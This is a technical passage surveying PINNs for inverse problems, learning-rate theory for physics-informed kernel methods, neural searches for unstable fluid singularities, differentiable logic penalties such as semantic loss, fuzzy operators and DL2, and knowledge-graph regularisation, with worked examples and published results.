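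*Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* (Zhang, Alla and Karniadakis, 2026) compared the two methods on four simulated problems. The unknowns were a force driving a one-dimensional flow, the permeability of porous ground, a reaction term in three dimensions, and the viscosity of a fluid flowing past a cylinder. Where possible, both methods used the same optimiser, numerical precision and representation of the unknown.

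For inverse problems, the adjoint method was the better choice when the unknown was a set of values on a grid. PINNs suited unknowns that were themselves neural networks, such as a material law that depends on the state of the system. For problems that evolve in time, the adjoint method must store and differentiate the whole history of the simulation, and PINNs gave satisfactory answers with less computation. The best result came from starting the adjoint method from a PINN's answer, which gave the adjoint method's accuracy with about half the usual computation.

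Noise matters more here than in a forward problem, because the coefficient has to come from the data. *NewPINNs* (2026) recovered a transport coefficient whose true value was 2. The estimate was 2.0017 ± 0.0023 at the lowest noise level and 2.0080 ± 0.0028 with 15% noise. The second error is below 0.5%, but it is nearly three times the stated spread, which suggests a small bias. This method replaces the residual with a conventional solver inside the training loop, so its loss is related to the one above but not the same.

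*naPINN* (2026) kept the residual and tested on measurements that included gross errors. The estimate of the unknown coefficient started at 1.0, and the true value was 0.3. An ordinary PINN got fairly close to the true value, and a version that learned to give suspicious measurements less weight cut the remaining error by a factor of two to six.

If the measurements contain no information about an unknown coefficient, adding the equation to the loss can't determine it. For example, if the rod starts at the temperature of the ice water, its temperature never changes, and every value of $\kappa$ fits equally well. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) makes the general point that physical constraints narrow the possible answers but usually do not make an undetermined coefficient determinable.

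### What theory proves about the benefit

Statisticians have begun to calculate how much a differential equation reduces the need for data. The main results come from Nathan Doumèche, Gérard Biau, Claire Boyer and, in later papers, Francis Bach. They study a function $f^*$ that someone has measured with noise at $n$ random points and that satisfies $\mathcal D(f^*) = 0$ at least roughly, where $\mathcal D$ is a known combination of derivatives. For the heat equation, $\mathcal D(f)$ is the residual. In *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024), the estimate is the function that minimises

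$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)^2 + \nu\,\|f\|^2_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda\,\|\mathcal D(f)\|^2$$

The first term measures the fit to the measurements $Y_i$ at the points $X_i$. The second penalises the size of the function and its derivatives, which favours smooth functions. The third is the squared residual integrated over the whole region, as if there were a collocation point everywhere.

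The proof uses the fact that this is a kernel method when $\mathcal D$ is linear. A kernel method predicts the value at a new point as a weighted combination of the measured values, with an exact formula for the weights. Existing theory then bounds the expected squared error in terms of the effective dimension, which a physical law lowers. The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent features of the function that the data still have to determine.

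Doumèche and colleagues carry the calculation through for the simplest law, $f' = 0$, under which the function is constant. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is at most of the order

$$\|\mathcal D(f^*)\|\; n^{-2/3} + C\, n^{-1}$$

where $C$ depends on the function and the noise. If the law holds exactly, the first term vanishes and the error falls as $n^{-1}$. Otherwise it eventually falls as $n^{-2/3}$, the best possible rate without the law, though a nearly correct law still makes the first term small. To reduce the squared error a hundredfold takes 100 times as much data at the faster rate and 1,000 times as much at the slower one.

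In tests of the result on simulated data with up to 10,000 points, the fitted exponent was −1.02 for a constant function and −0.77 for a function with a slight V shape, which breaks the law. Both are at least as good as the theory guarantees.

A follow-up, *Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024), studied more interesting equations. The damped oscillator $f'' + f' + f = 0$ shows most clearly where the gain comes from. Every solution is a weighted sum of two known curves, so the data have to determine only the two weights instead of an arbitrary smooth function. The method recovered the curve from ten very noisy points, and its squared error fell about as $n^{-1.1}$, where $n$ is the number of points.

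The same paper tested an imperfect law, using a true function with a large part that satisfied the heat equation and a small part that didn't. With up to about 100 measurements, an estimate that followed the equation almost exactly was more accurate than one based on data alone, but then it stopped improving. A third estimate, whose penalty weight $\lambda$ shrank in proportion to $1/n$, did well with few measurements, kept improving with many, and was still more accurate than the data-only estimate beyond 1,000 measurements.

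These guarantees hold under several assumptions:

- The equation is linear, which excludes most equations of fluid flow.
- The measurement points are independent random draws, and they don't pile up too heavily in any one place.
- Extreme noise is rare, as it is for a bell curve.
- The true function is smooth enough for the number of inputs.
- The weights $\nu$ and $\lambda$ have suitable values. The best $\lambda$ depends on how badly the law fails, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice one has to tune it on held-back data.

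The theory also concerns the function that minimises the objective, which gradient descent may not reach. For a convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at constant speed, Doumèche and colleagues obtained a relative error of about $10^{-8}$ with the kernel method, compared with a published error of 0.75 for a plain PINN.

The guarantees for PINNs themselves are weaker. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *Convergence and error analysis of PINNs*, showed that ordinary training can overfit systematically, and that a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, can address this. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) gives a convergence rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for linear equations when additional regularisation is used. A smooth kernel method converges faster without any physics, so this result doesn't yet explain any advantage of PINNs.

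A finite number of collocation points may be enough for the full benefit. In *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026) studied $n$ measurements of a function $f^*$ and $m$ observations of $\mathcal D(f^*)$. Once $m$ passes a problem-dependent threshold, the error falls as fast as if the constraint held perfectly everywhere. In their examples, the rate improves from $n^{-1/4}$ to as much as $n^{-1/2}$. They measure the error rather than its square, so $n^{-1/2}$ here corresponds to the $n^{-1}$ above.

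### The search for unstable singularities

Most PINNs are not very accurate by the standards of numerical mathematics. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, showed how well the approach can work on carefully chosen problems. The researchers looked for solutions of fluid equations in which a smooth flow develops infinite gradients in a finite time. Such a singularity is unstable if the slightest change to the starting flow prevents it. An ordinary simulation that steps forward in time has great trouble finding an unstable singularity, because small errors grow and push the flow away from it.

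The team avoided stepping through time by assuming that the flow keeps the same shape as it shrinks towards the singularity. If the singularity forms at $t = 1$, the solution has the form

$$\phi(x,t) = (1-t)^{k}\, \Phi(y), \qquad y = \frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\gamma}}$$

Substituting this into the fluid equation removes time and leaves an equation for the fixed shape $\Phi$. Smooth shapes seem to exist only for isolated values of the scaling rate $\gamma$, so the search has to find $\Phi$ and $\gamma$ together. This task resembles an inverse problem, but with no measurements.

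Wang and colleagues studied three systems: a one-dimensional model called the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation, flow through a porous material such as soil, and the Boussinesq equations. The Boussinesq equations with a boundary closely match the three-dimensional Euler equations for a frictionless fluid that is symmetric about an axis. In the table, the "first unstable" solution has one independent direction in which a small disturbance grows, the second has two, and so on.

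| System | Solutions | Largest residual, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | Stable and first unstable, both already known | $10^{-13}$ |
| CCF | Second unstable, new | $10^{-7}$ |
| Porous material | Stable and three unstable, all new | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq | Stable, already known, and three unstable, new | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

An earlier PINN for the Boussinesq equations had errors of about $10^{-3}$. A residual of $10^{-13}$ is close to the rounding error of standard double-precision arithmetic. Each of these figures is the largest residual on a dense grid, which is a stricter measure than an average over collocation points.

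Much of the accuracy came from building known features of the solution into the network. The researchers mapped infinite space onto a finite region and multiplied the network's output by factors that gave it the right symmetry and decay far away. They also fixed its value at one point to rule out a flow of zero everywhere, which satisfies the equations. Penalising the residual alone could produce spiky solutions that were accurate only near the collocation points, so they also penalised the residual's derivatives.

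The optimiser mattered just as much, because common methods such as Adam, a refinement of gradient descent, weren't accurate enough. The team used the Gauss–Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss from the slopes of the individual residuals and steps towards the predicted minimum. In the straight-line example above, it would reach $a = -0.62$ in one step from any starting value. For a network, it requires a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, or 100 million entries for 10,000 weights. This was practical here because the networks had at most tens of thousands of weights. The method reduced the largest residual for one CCF solution to about $10^{-8}$ in roughly three hours on one graphics processor.

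For the most accurate solutions, a second network then learned the error left by the first. Because that error is tiny, the equation for it is almost linear and much easier to solve. This stage reduced the CCF residuals by another five orders of magnitude.

Treating $\gamma$ as an ordinary trainable number worked for the stable solutions but was unreliable for the unstable ones. The researchers instead calculated it by requiring the solution to be smooth at the origin, or trained at several fixed values and estimated the value at which the residual would reach zero.

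A small residual doesn't prove that an exact solution lies nearby, so they also examined how small disturbances to each solution would grow. The $n$-th unstable solution had $n$ growing disturbances, as expected. The CCF solutions with residuals near $10^{-13}$ are accurate enough to support a computer-assisted proof, in which the computer keeps strict bounds on every rounding error.

Wang and colleagues do not claim that their method is faster, and they do not recommend PINNs as general-purpose solvers. They adapted the network to each equation through repeated experiment and analysis. They did not find a singularity for the three-dimensional Euler equations without a boundary. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) extended the method to solutions with steeper gradients and confirmed a fourth unstable solution for the porous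 material.

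## Turning logic rules into penalties

A logic rule such as "every image belongs to exactly one class" is either true or false, so it has no residual as an equation does. Suppose a network sorts images into three classes and returns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. We could count any output above 0.5 as "yes" and add a penalty of 1 whenever the number of yeses isn't one. Here the penalty is 0, and it stays 0 if a small change in the weights turns 0.7 into 0.69. For outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the penalty is 1, and small changes don't affect that either. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent can't use this penalty.

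Researchers have two main ways to turn a logic rule into a penalty. Semantic loss keeps the rule either true or false and computes the penalty from the probability that it holds. Fuzzy logic gives the rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output $p_i$ as the probability that a statement is true, such as "this image is in class $i$". Imagine tossing a separate biased coin for each statement. The semantic loss of a rule $\alpha$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the coins come up in a way that satisfies it:

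$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

Here $x$ is an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to every statement, and the sum covers only the assignments that satisfy the rule. For "exactly one class" and outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are three of them:

| Class that is true | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
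| Second | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Third | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.582 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.582 \approx 0.54$. Raising the first output increases the total of 0.582 at a rate of 0.46, while raising the second or third decreases it at a rate of 0.39 or 0.38. Training therefore raises the first output from 0.7 and lowers the other two. Outputs of one third each have a higher loss, 0.81, and outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.04. The rule doesn't favour any class, so a confident wrong answer also has a loss near zero.

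The formula depends only on which assignments satisfy the rule, so logically equivalent versions of a rule always have the same loss. Xu and colleagues also proved that, apart from a constant factor, no other function meets a list of conditions they consider natural. Two of these conditions are that making a rule stricter never lowers its loss and that a rule about a single output acts like an ordinary label.

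### Experiments with semantic loss

Xu and colleagues first tested the "exactly one class" rule on unlabelled images. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, FASHION has pictures of clothing in the same format, and CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Images | Labels used | Without the rule | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
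| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | All | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| FASHION | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| FASHION | All | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% |

The penalty helps a lot when labels are scarce, but makes no real difference when every image is labeled. A network that fits all its labels almost perfectly already satisfies the rule, so the penalty is close to zero.

The rule contains no information about digits or clothes. It helps by pushing the network to choose one class for each unlabelled image, which tends to move the boundaries between classes away from regions crowded with images. An entropy penalty, which rewards confident predictions without using any logic, reached 96.3% with 100 MNIST labels. Most of the 20-point improvement therefore came from making predictions more confident, and the logical formula added about 2 points. The researchers used 10,000 held-back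 images to choose the weight $\lambda$, which someone with only 100 labels couldn't do. This probably matters little, since they tried only five values and 0.005 was nearly always the best or close to it.

Semantic loss has a clearer advantage for rules that tie many outputs together. In one test, a network had to find the shortest route between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections missing. The network had a yes-or-no output for each connection, and the rule required the chosen connections to form a path between the two points. In another test, a network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicted their ranking of four more. Every training example had a full label in both tests.

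| | Route, plain | Route, with rule | Ranking, plain | Ranking, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Answer obeys the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Individual outputs correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The penalty slightly reduced the accuracy of individual outputs but made them consistent with one another far more often. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose simple networks, so the baselines were weak. Picking one of the 24 possible sushi rankings at random would be right about 4% of the time, more often than the plain network. Even with the penalty, 30% of the predicted routes weren't valid paths, whereas a layer with the rule built in would exclude all invalid paths.

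### The cost of counting

A set of $n$ yes-or-no outputs has $2^n$ possible assignments. A 4-by-4 grid has 24 connections, so a direct calculation would check almost 17 million combinations for every training example. The sum over the assignments that satisfy the rule is called a weighted model count. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

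Xu and colleagues reduce the work through knowledge compilation. Before training, a program rewrites the rule as a circuit of ANDs and ORs. The branches of each OR can't be true together, so their probabilities can be added. The parts of each AND share no statements, so their probabilities can be multiplied. One pass through the circuit then calculates the probability of satisfying the rule, and a backward pass gives the gradient. For "exactly one of $n$ classes", the work grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

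The circuit itself can be the obstacle. As Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, explain, its size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. They list several ways to cut the cost:

- Sample some of the satisfying assignments instead of adding up all of them.
- Stop the count early, with guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the answer.
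- Rearrange the circuit so that a graphics processor can evaluate many parts at once.
- Train a second network to approximate the count.

Faster hardware doesn't remove the exponential growth, and the approximations may reduce accuracy. But some approximate methods work at a large scale, including one for protein design that was trained on examples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

### The dispute over independent outputs

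The formula for semantic loss multiplies the network's output probabilities as though they were independent, which simplifies both the network and the calculation. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this assumption distorts what a network learns. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps must never be on together. If a photograph shows that one lamp is on but not which, a sensible prediction is 50% for "only red" and 50% for "only green". Independent outputs of 0.5 can't express this, because they also give "both on" a probability of 25%.

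If $r$ and $g$ are the outputs for the two lamps, the probability of satisfying the rule is $1 - rg$. It reaches 1 only if $r$ or $g$ is zero, so training on the rule alone pushes the network to rule out one lamp without any evidence. The researchers proved more generally that, with independent outputs, semantic loss reaches its minimum only when some outputs are exactly 0 or 1 and those values are enough to guarantee the rule. The minima are also usually disconnected, which makes training harder. A network with a separate output for every combination of lamp states avoids both problems but needs $2^n$ outputs for $n$ statements.

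Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the bias came from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They represented each lamp with an MNIST image, a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off", and trained the networks only on whether each pair obeyed the rule. When the training pairs included violations, networks with independent outputs learned to classify each lamp almost perfectly. Without violations, the networks predicted "both off" for every pair. They also point out that semantic loss is often used alongside ordinary labels, a setting the original analysis doesn't cover.

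*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), a rejoinder, uses a task in which examples of both kinds weren't enough. Each image in a pair showed a 0 or a 1, and the label recorded only whether the two digits differed. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, a swap that nothing in the data could have prevented. This is a reasoning shortcut, the term *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses for correct labels reached through wrongly identified concepts. A network with one output per pair of digits, trained with a different loss, gave each of the two possible readings a probability of 0.5, which correctly reflects the uncertainty.

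The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2024 theorem holds for networks with independent outputs, and the traffic-light experiment shows that the harm can disappear when the labels determine what each output means. Marra and colleagues describe independence as a modelling choice that some systems don't make. Assuming independence does little harm when each image has one clear answer and the aim is a confident prediction. It matters more when something blocks part of the view, as can happen to a self-driving car, or when the labels fit several interpretations.

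### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic replaces "and", "or" and "if–then" with arithmetic on truth values from 0 to 1. "Not A" is usually $1 - a$, where $a$ is the truth value of A. The other operators have several sets of formulas, which all agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1 but differ in between. In this table, "if A then B" means "not A, or B".

| Operators | A and B | A or B | If A then B | Value at $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.2$ |
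|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ | $1 - a + ab$ | 0.28 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ | $\min(1, a + b)$ | $\min(1, 1 - a + b)$ | 0.30 |
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ | $\max(1 - a, b)$ | 0.20 |

The penalty is typically one minus the truth value, or minus its logarithm. The three truth values are close, but their slopes differ more. With the product operators, training raises $b$ at a rate of 0.9 and lowers $a$ at a rate of 0.8. With the Łukasiewicz operators, it raises $b$ and lowers $a$ at a rate of 1. With the Gödel operators, it raises $b$ at a rate of 1 and does not change $a$.

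Fuzzy penalties can also depend on how someone writes the rule. "Exactly one class" can be a list of the three allowed cases, as in the calculation for semantic loss. It can also be a set of conditions: at least one class is true, and no two are true together. Here are the truth values for outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Method | List of cases | Set of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss (probability) | 0.582 | 0.582 |
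| Product | 0.542 | 0.614 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gödel | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the Łukasiewicz version, the set of conditions has a truth value of 1 whenever the outputs add up to one. Most classifiers' outputs do, so this penalty would never change them. The Gödel values happen to agree here, but "A or not A", which is always true in ordinary logic, has a Gödel truth value of only 0.7 when $a = 0.7$.

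Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to include Łukasiewicz logic in their MNIST comparison. One way of writing the rule always gave 1, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither was useful for training. The test may have been unfair, because one of the formulas printed in their appendix describes "exactly two" classes.

### Logic Tensor Networks and the choice of operators

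Many rules apply to every object in a dataset. Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, handle these rules with fuzzy logic. Each property or relation in a rule, such as "is a chair" or "is part of", is a neural network that takes objects and returns a truth value. Training adjusts these networks to make the rules as true as possible.

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, work through a rule of this kind: any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. In their example, the first object in a picture is a chair with truth 0.9, and the second is part of it with truth 0.95. The second is a cushion with truth 0.5 and an armrest with truth 0.1. With product operators, the rule has a truth value of 0.612 over all pairs of objects. The steepest slope, 0.77, belongs to "the second object is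 a cushion", compared with 0.43 for "armrest". The correction therefore favours the more plausible explanation.

The operator for "every object" turns out to matter most:

- The Gödel minimum corrects only the object that breaks the rule most. For the rule "all ravens are black", this may be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint.
- The Łukasiewicz version has a gradient only if almost every object already satisfies the rule. For $n$ objects with random truth values, the chance of this is $1/n!$, or about one in 3.6 million for ten objects.
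- The logarithm of the product gives every object its own term, with a steeper slope for those that satisfy the rule least.

If–then rules raise a further problem. Suppose the rule is "if raven, then black", and a network returns 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black". Training can raise "black" or lower "raven". Most things that aren't black aren't ravens, so lowering "raven" is usually right. But a common alternative to the Gödel formula in the table gives the value 1 if $a \le b$ and $b$ otherwise, and training with it can only raise "black", however unsure the network is about "raven".

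The researchers tested the operators on MNIST with labels for 1% of the images. One set of rules described when two images show the same digit, and the other described when two digits add up to nine. A network without rules reached 95.2%. With the first set of rules, the product operators reached 96.5%, the Gödel operators 95.3% and the Łukasiewicz operators 94.9%. The alternative Gödel formula, combined with better operators for the rest of the rule, reached 90.5%.

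The best result, 98.0%, used both sets of rules, with operators from different families. The usual laws of logic no longer hold when operators are mixed this way, so the wording of each rule matters even more. Training took nearly two hours instead of 35 minutes, and a method without logic rules had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labels.

### Rules about quantities, and rules as a teacher

DL2, a method that Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, suits rules that compare numbers. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives its main translations. "True" becomes 0, and $a \le b$ becomes $\max(a - b, 0)$, the same penalty as for an ordinary bound. "And" adds the penalties, and "or" multiplies them, so the product is zero if either condition holds. For the rule "the temperature is at most 30, or the valve is at least half open", a temperature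 of 33 with the valve 0.3 open gives penalties of 3 and 0.2, and their product is 0.6.

DL2's penalty has no upper limit, so the units matter. In a rule that joins the two conditions with "and", an error of 3 degrees would far outweigh an error of 0.2 in the valve unless someone rescaled them first. Writing the same condition twice doubles its penalty, so DL2, too, depends on how a rule is worded.

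Zhiting Hu and colleagues took a different route in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016). Their method uses the rules to correct the network's predictions, then trains the network to imitate the corrected version, called the teacher. If the network gives an answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and $r(y)$ is the degree to which that answer satisfies the rule, the teacher's probability is

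$$q(y) \;\propto\; p(y)\, e^{-C\,(1 - r(y))}$$

where $C$ sets the strength of the rule. Suppose the task is to judge film reviews, and the rule is that in a sentence of the form "A but B", the opinion in B counts. For "the acting is fine but the plot is dull", the network gives 0.6 to "favourable" and 0.4 to "unfavourable". With $C = 2$, the rule multiplies the 0.6 by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and leaves the 0.4 unchanged. After rescaling, the teacher gives 0.17 to "favourable" and 0.83 to "unfavourable". The loss then rewards the network for matching both the true label and the teacher, and the teacher changes as the network improves.

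This method never differentiates the rule, so $r$ can be 0 or 1. However, the computer has to score every possible answer, which is easy for two opinions but not for a route across a large grid. Marra and colleagues describe several newer methods that also train a network by gradient descent without differentiating the logic.

### Comparing the penalties

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) compared fuzzy operators on MNIST Addition, where the network sees two digits but learns only from their sum. The network recognised 91.7% of individual digits with the product operators, 87.5% with the Łukasiewicz operators and 82.9% with the Gödel operators. The product operators also did best in the 2020 tests, but there the Gödel operators slightly outperformed the Łukasiewicz ones. Training times were similar, so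 speed is little reason to choose either of the others over the product operators.

Takemura and Inoue then compared whole methods on a single rule: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The training data included sixes, but none were labelled. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language, calculates exact probabilities as semantic loss does. DeepStochLog uses grammars whose rules have probabilities, and Takemura and Inoue's own method encodes logic rules in a matrix.

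| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Matrix method | 96.7% | 92.3% |

Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks both did worse overall than a network with no rule. They satisfied the rule vacuously, by hardly ever classifying an upside-down six as a 9. Semantic loss does not avoid this problem here because each statement appears only once in the rule, so the rule's probability equals its truth value under the product operators.

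The methods ranked differently on another task, where the label was the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by a number from 2 to 10. For divisors in the middle of that range, semantic loss and DeepProbLog were among the best methods, slightly ahead of the matrix method. Each label there restricts the possible digits much more than the upside-down rule does.

Semantic loss is the natural choice when a rule links many yes-or-no outputs, as in a route or a ranking, and compiles into a circuit of manageable size. For simple rules about every object in a large dataset, product operators with the logarithm take less computation and have the best record among fuzzy methods. DL2 suits rules that compare quantities, while a teacher is useful when someone can check a rule but not differentiate it. If–then rules need the most care, especially when the "then" part has no labels.

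There is less evidence for choosing between DL2 and fuzzy logic. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found that fuzzy logic worked better for if–then rules and DL2 slightly better for a rule about groups of classes. But a poorly chosen $\lambda$ could reverse the ranking and make an operator that should do badly look best.

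## Using a knowledge graph to guide training

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two entities and a named relation, such as "*Interstellar* belongs to science fiction". The relation has a direction, since the film belongs to the genre and not the other way round. PrimeKG, a medical graph, contains about four million relations among drugs, proteins, diseases and other entities.

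A knowledge graph can guide training in three ways. A smoothness penalty encourages the model to give similar outputs for linked items. A rule penalty acts on the vectors that represent entities and relations. Message passing sends information along the graph's links within the neural network, which changes the network's structure without adding a term to the loss.

### Smoothness penalties

Let $f_i$ be the output for item $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between items $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is none. The penalty is

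$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

Suppose a user gave one film 10 points and a linked film 4. If $\lambda w = 1$, the full loss is

$$(f_1 - 10)^2 + (f_2 - 4)^2 + (f_1 - f_2)^2$$

which is smallest at $f_1 = 8$ and $f_2 = 6$. If the user never rated the second film, the middle term disappears and the minimum is at 10 for both films. In general, the penalty is lowest when an unlabelled item has the weighted average of its neighbours' outputs. A network may not reach these values exactly, because changing a weight to improve one output also changes the others.

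In genetics, a neighbour average is a strong predictor by itself. In *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors*, Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026) predicted how switching off a gene changes the activity of the other genes in a cell. For each gene outside the training data, they averaged the changes measured when its neighbours in the graph were switched off. On four human cell lines, this average beat every other method tested except TxPert, a graph-based network. For 60% of genes, it came close to the limit set by experimental noise. However, part of the graph came from earlier experiments that also disturbed genes, so the method did not rely on textbook biology alone.

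There is less evidence that the penalty improves a network. In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten recommender systems that use knowledge graphs, including KGCN and KGNN-LS, which adds a variant of the smoothness penalty to KGCN. They measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over users of 1/r, where r is the position of the first suitable item in a user's list.

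| Data | KGCN | KGNN-LS, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| Amazon (books) | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 0.340 | 0.349 |
| Last.FM (musicians) | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The penalty made almost no difference on two datasets, helped slightly on a third and hurt on a fourth. When the researchers linked each film only to itself, which left nothing to smooth, KGNN-LS scored 0.706 on MovieLens.

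### Rules for graph embeddings

A graph embedding represents every entity and relation as a vector, or list of numbers. A formula combines the three vectors of a triple into a score, and training raises the scores of known facts. High-scoring triples that are missing from the graph then serve as predictions, a task known as link prediction. In a simple model called DistMult, the score for entities $a$ and $b$ and relation $r$ is

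$$s_r(a,b) = \sum_i r_i\, a_i\, b_i$$

Training on facts alone doesn't ensure consistent predictions. A model may give "Paris is the capital of France" a high score and "Paris is located in France" a low one. KALE, which Shu Guo and colleagues published in 2016, adds rules such as "capital of implies located in" to the training. According to the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), KALE treats the scores as truth values, combines them into a truth value for the rule using the product formula from fuzzy logic, and trains the model to raise that value.

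The rule has to be checked on particular entities, and a graph with 10,000 entities has about 100 million ordered pairs. *Logic Rules Powered Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) points out that many incorrect rules can satisfy the formula, since it depends only on the two scores. For example, any rule has a truth value of at least 0.9 for a pair whose "if" part scores 0.1. KALE's rules also allow no exceptions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules*, replaced them with rules that usually hold and applied these repeatedly as the embedding improved.

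Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, avoid listing pairs of entities. Their penalty for "capital of implies located in" is

$$\max\big(0,\; s_{\text{capital}}(a,b) - s_{\text{located}}(a,b)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are invented vectors instead of real places. Training alternates between finding the vectors that break the rule most and adjusting the model to reduce the violation.

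For DistMult, the worst violation has an exact formula. Suppose the vector for "capital of" is (0.6, 0.2), the vector for "located in" is (0.5, 0.4), and every number in an entity's vector lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second relation vector from the first gives (0.1, −0.2). The violation is largest when both entity vectors are (1, 0), which gives a penalty of 0.1. Raising the 0.5 to 0.6 makes the rule hold for every possible pair of entities.

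If the entity vectors can have negative entries and must have length 1, the worst violation depends only on how far apart the two relation vectors are. Training then pushes the two relations to be equal, as if being a city in France were the same as being its capital.

Minervini and colleagues tested the method on FB122, which has 112,476 facts about people, places and sport from the Freebase graph. They used it with ComplEx, a version of DistMult that uses complex numbers so that it can treat a relation's two directions differently. KALE builds on another model, TransE. The table gives the MRR separately for test facts that follow logically from the training facts and the rules, and for those that don't.

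| Model | All test facts | Facts that follow | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.480 | 0.630 | 0.296 |
| KALE | 0.523 | 0.684 | 0.325 |
| ComplEx | 0.641 | 0.887 | 0.329 |
| ComplEx with adversarial sets | 0.698 | 0.984 | 0.338 |

Most of the gain for ComplEx was on facts that a program could have derived by applying the rules directly. A version of KALE that added the derived facts to the training data also reached 0.523 overall. The rules also helped slightly with other facts, especially in KALE. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, adversarial sets raised the MRR from 0.356 to 0.366 with a fifth of the training data, and from 0.538 to 0.540 with half.

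### Message passing

In message passing, each entity starts with a vector that describes it, such as a summary of a drug's chemical structure. The network then calculates a new vector for each entity from its own vector and those of its neighbours. After two rounds, a drug's vector contains information about the proteins it acts on and the biological processes those proteins take part in. The loss measures only the fit to the data, so it has no penalty for disagreeing with the graph and no $\lambda$ to set.

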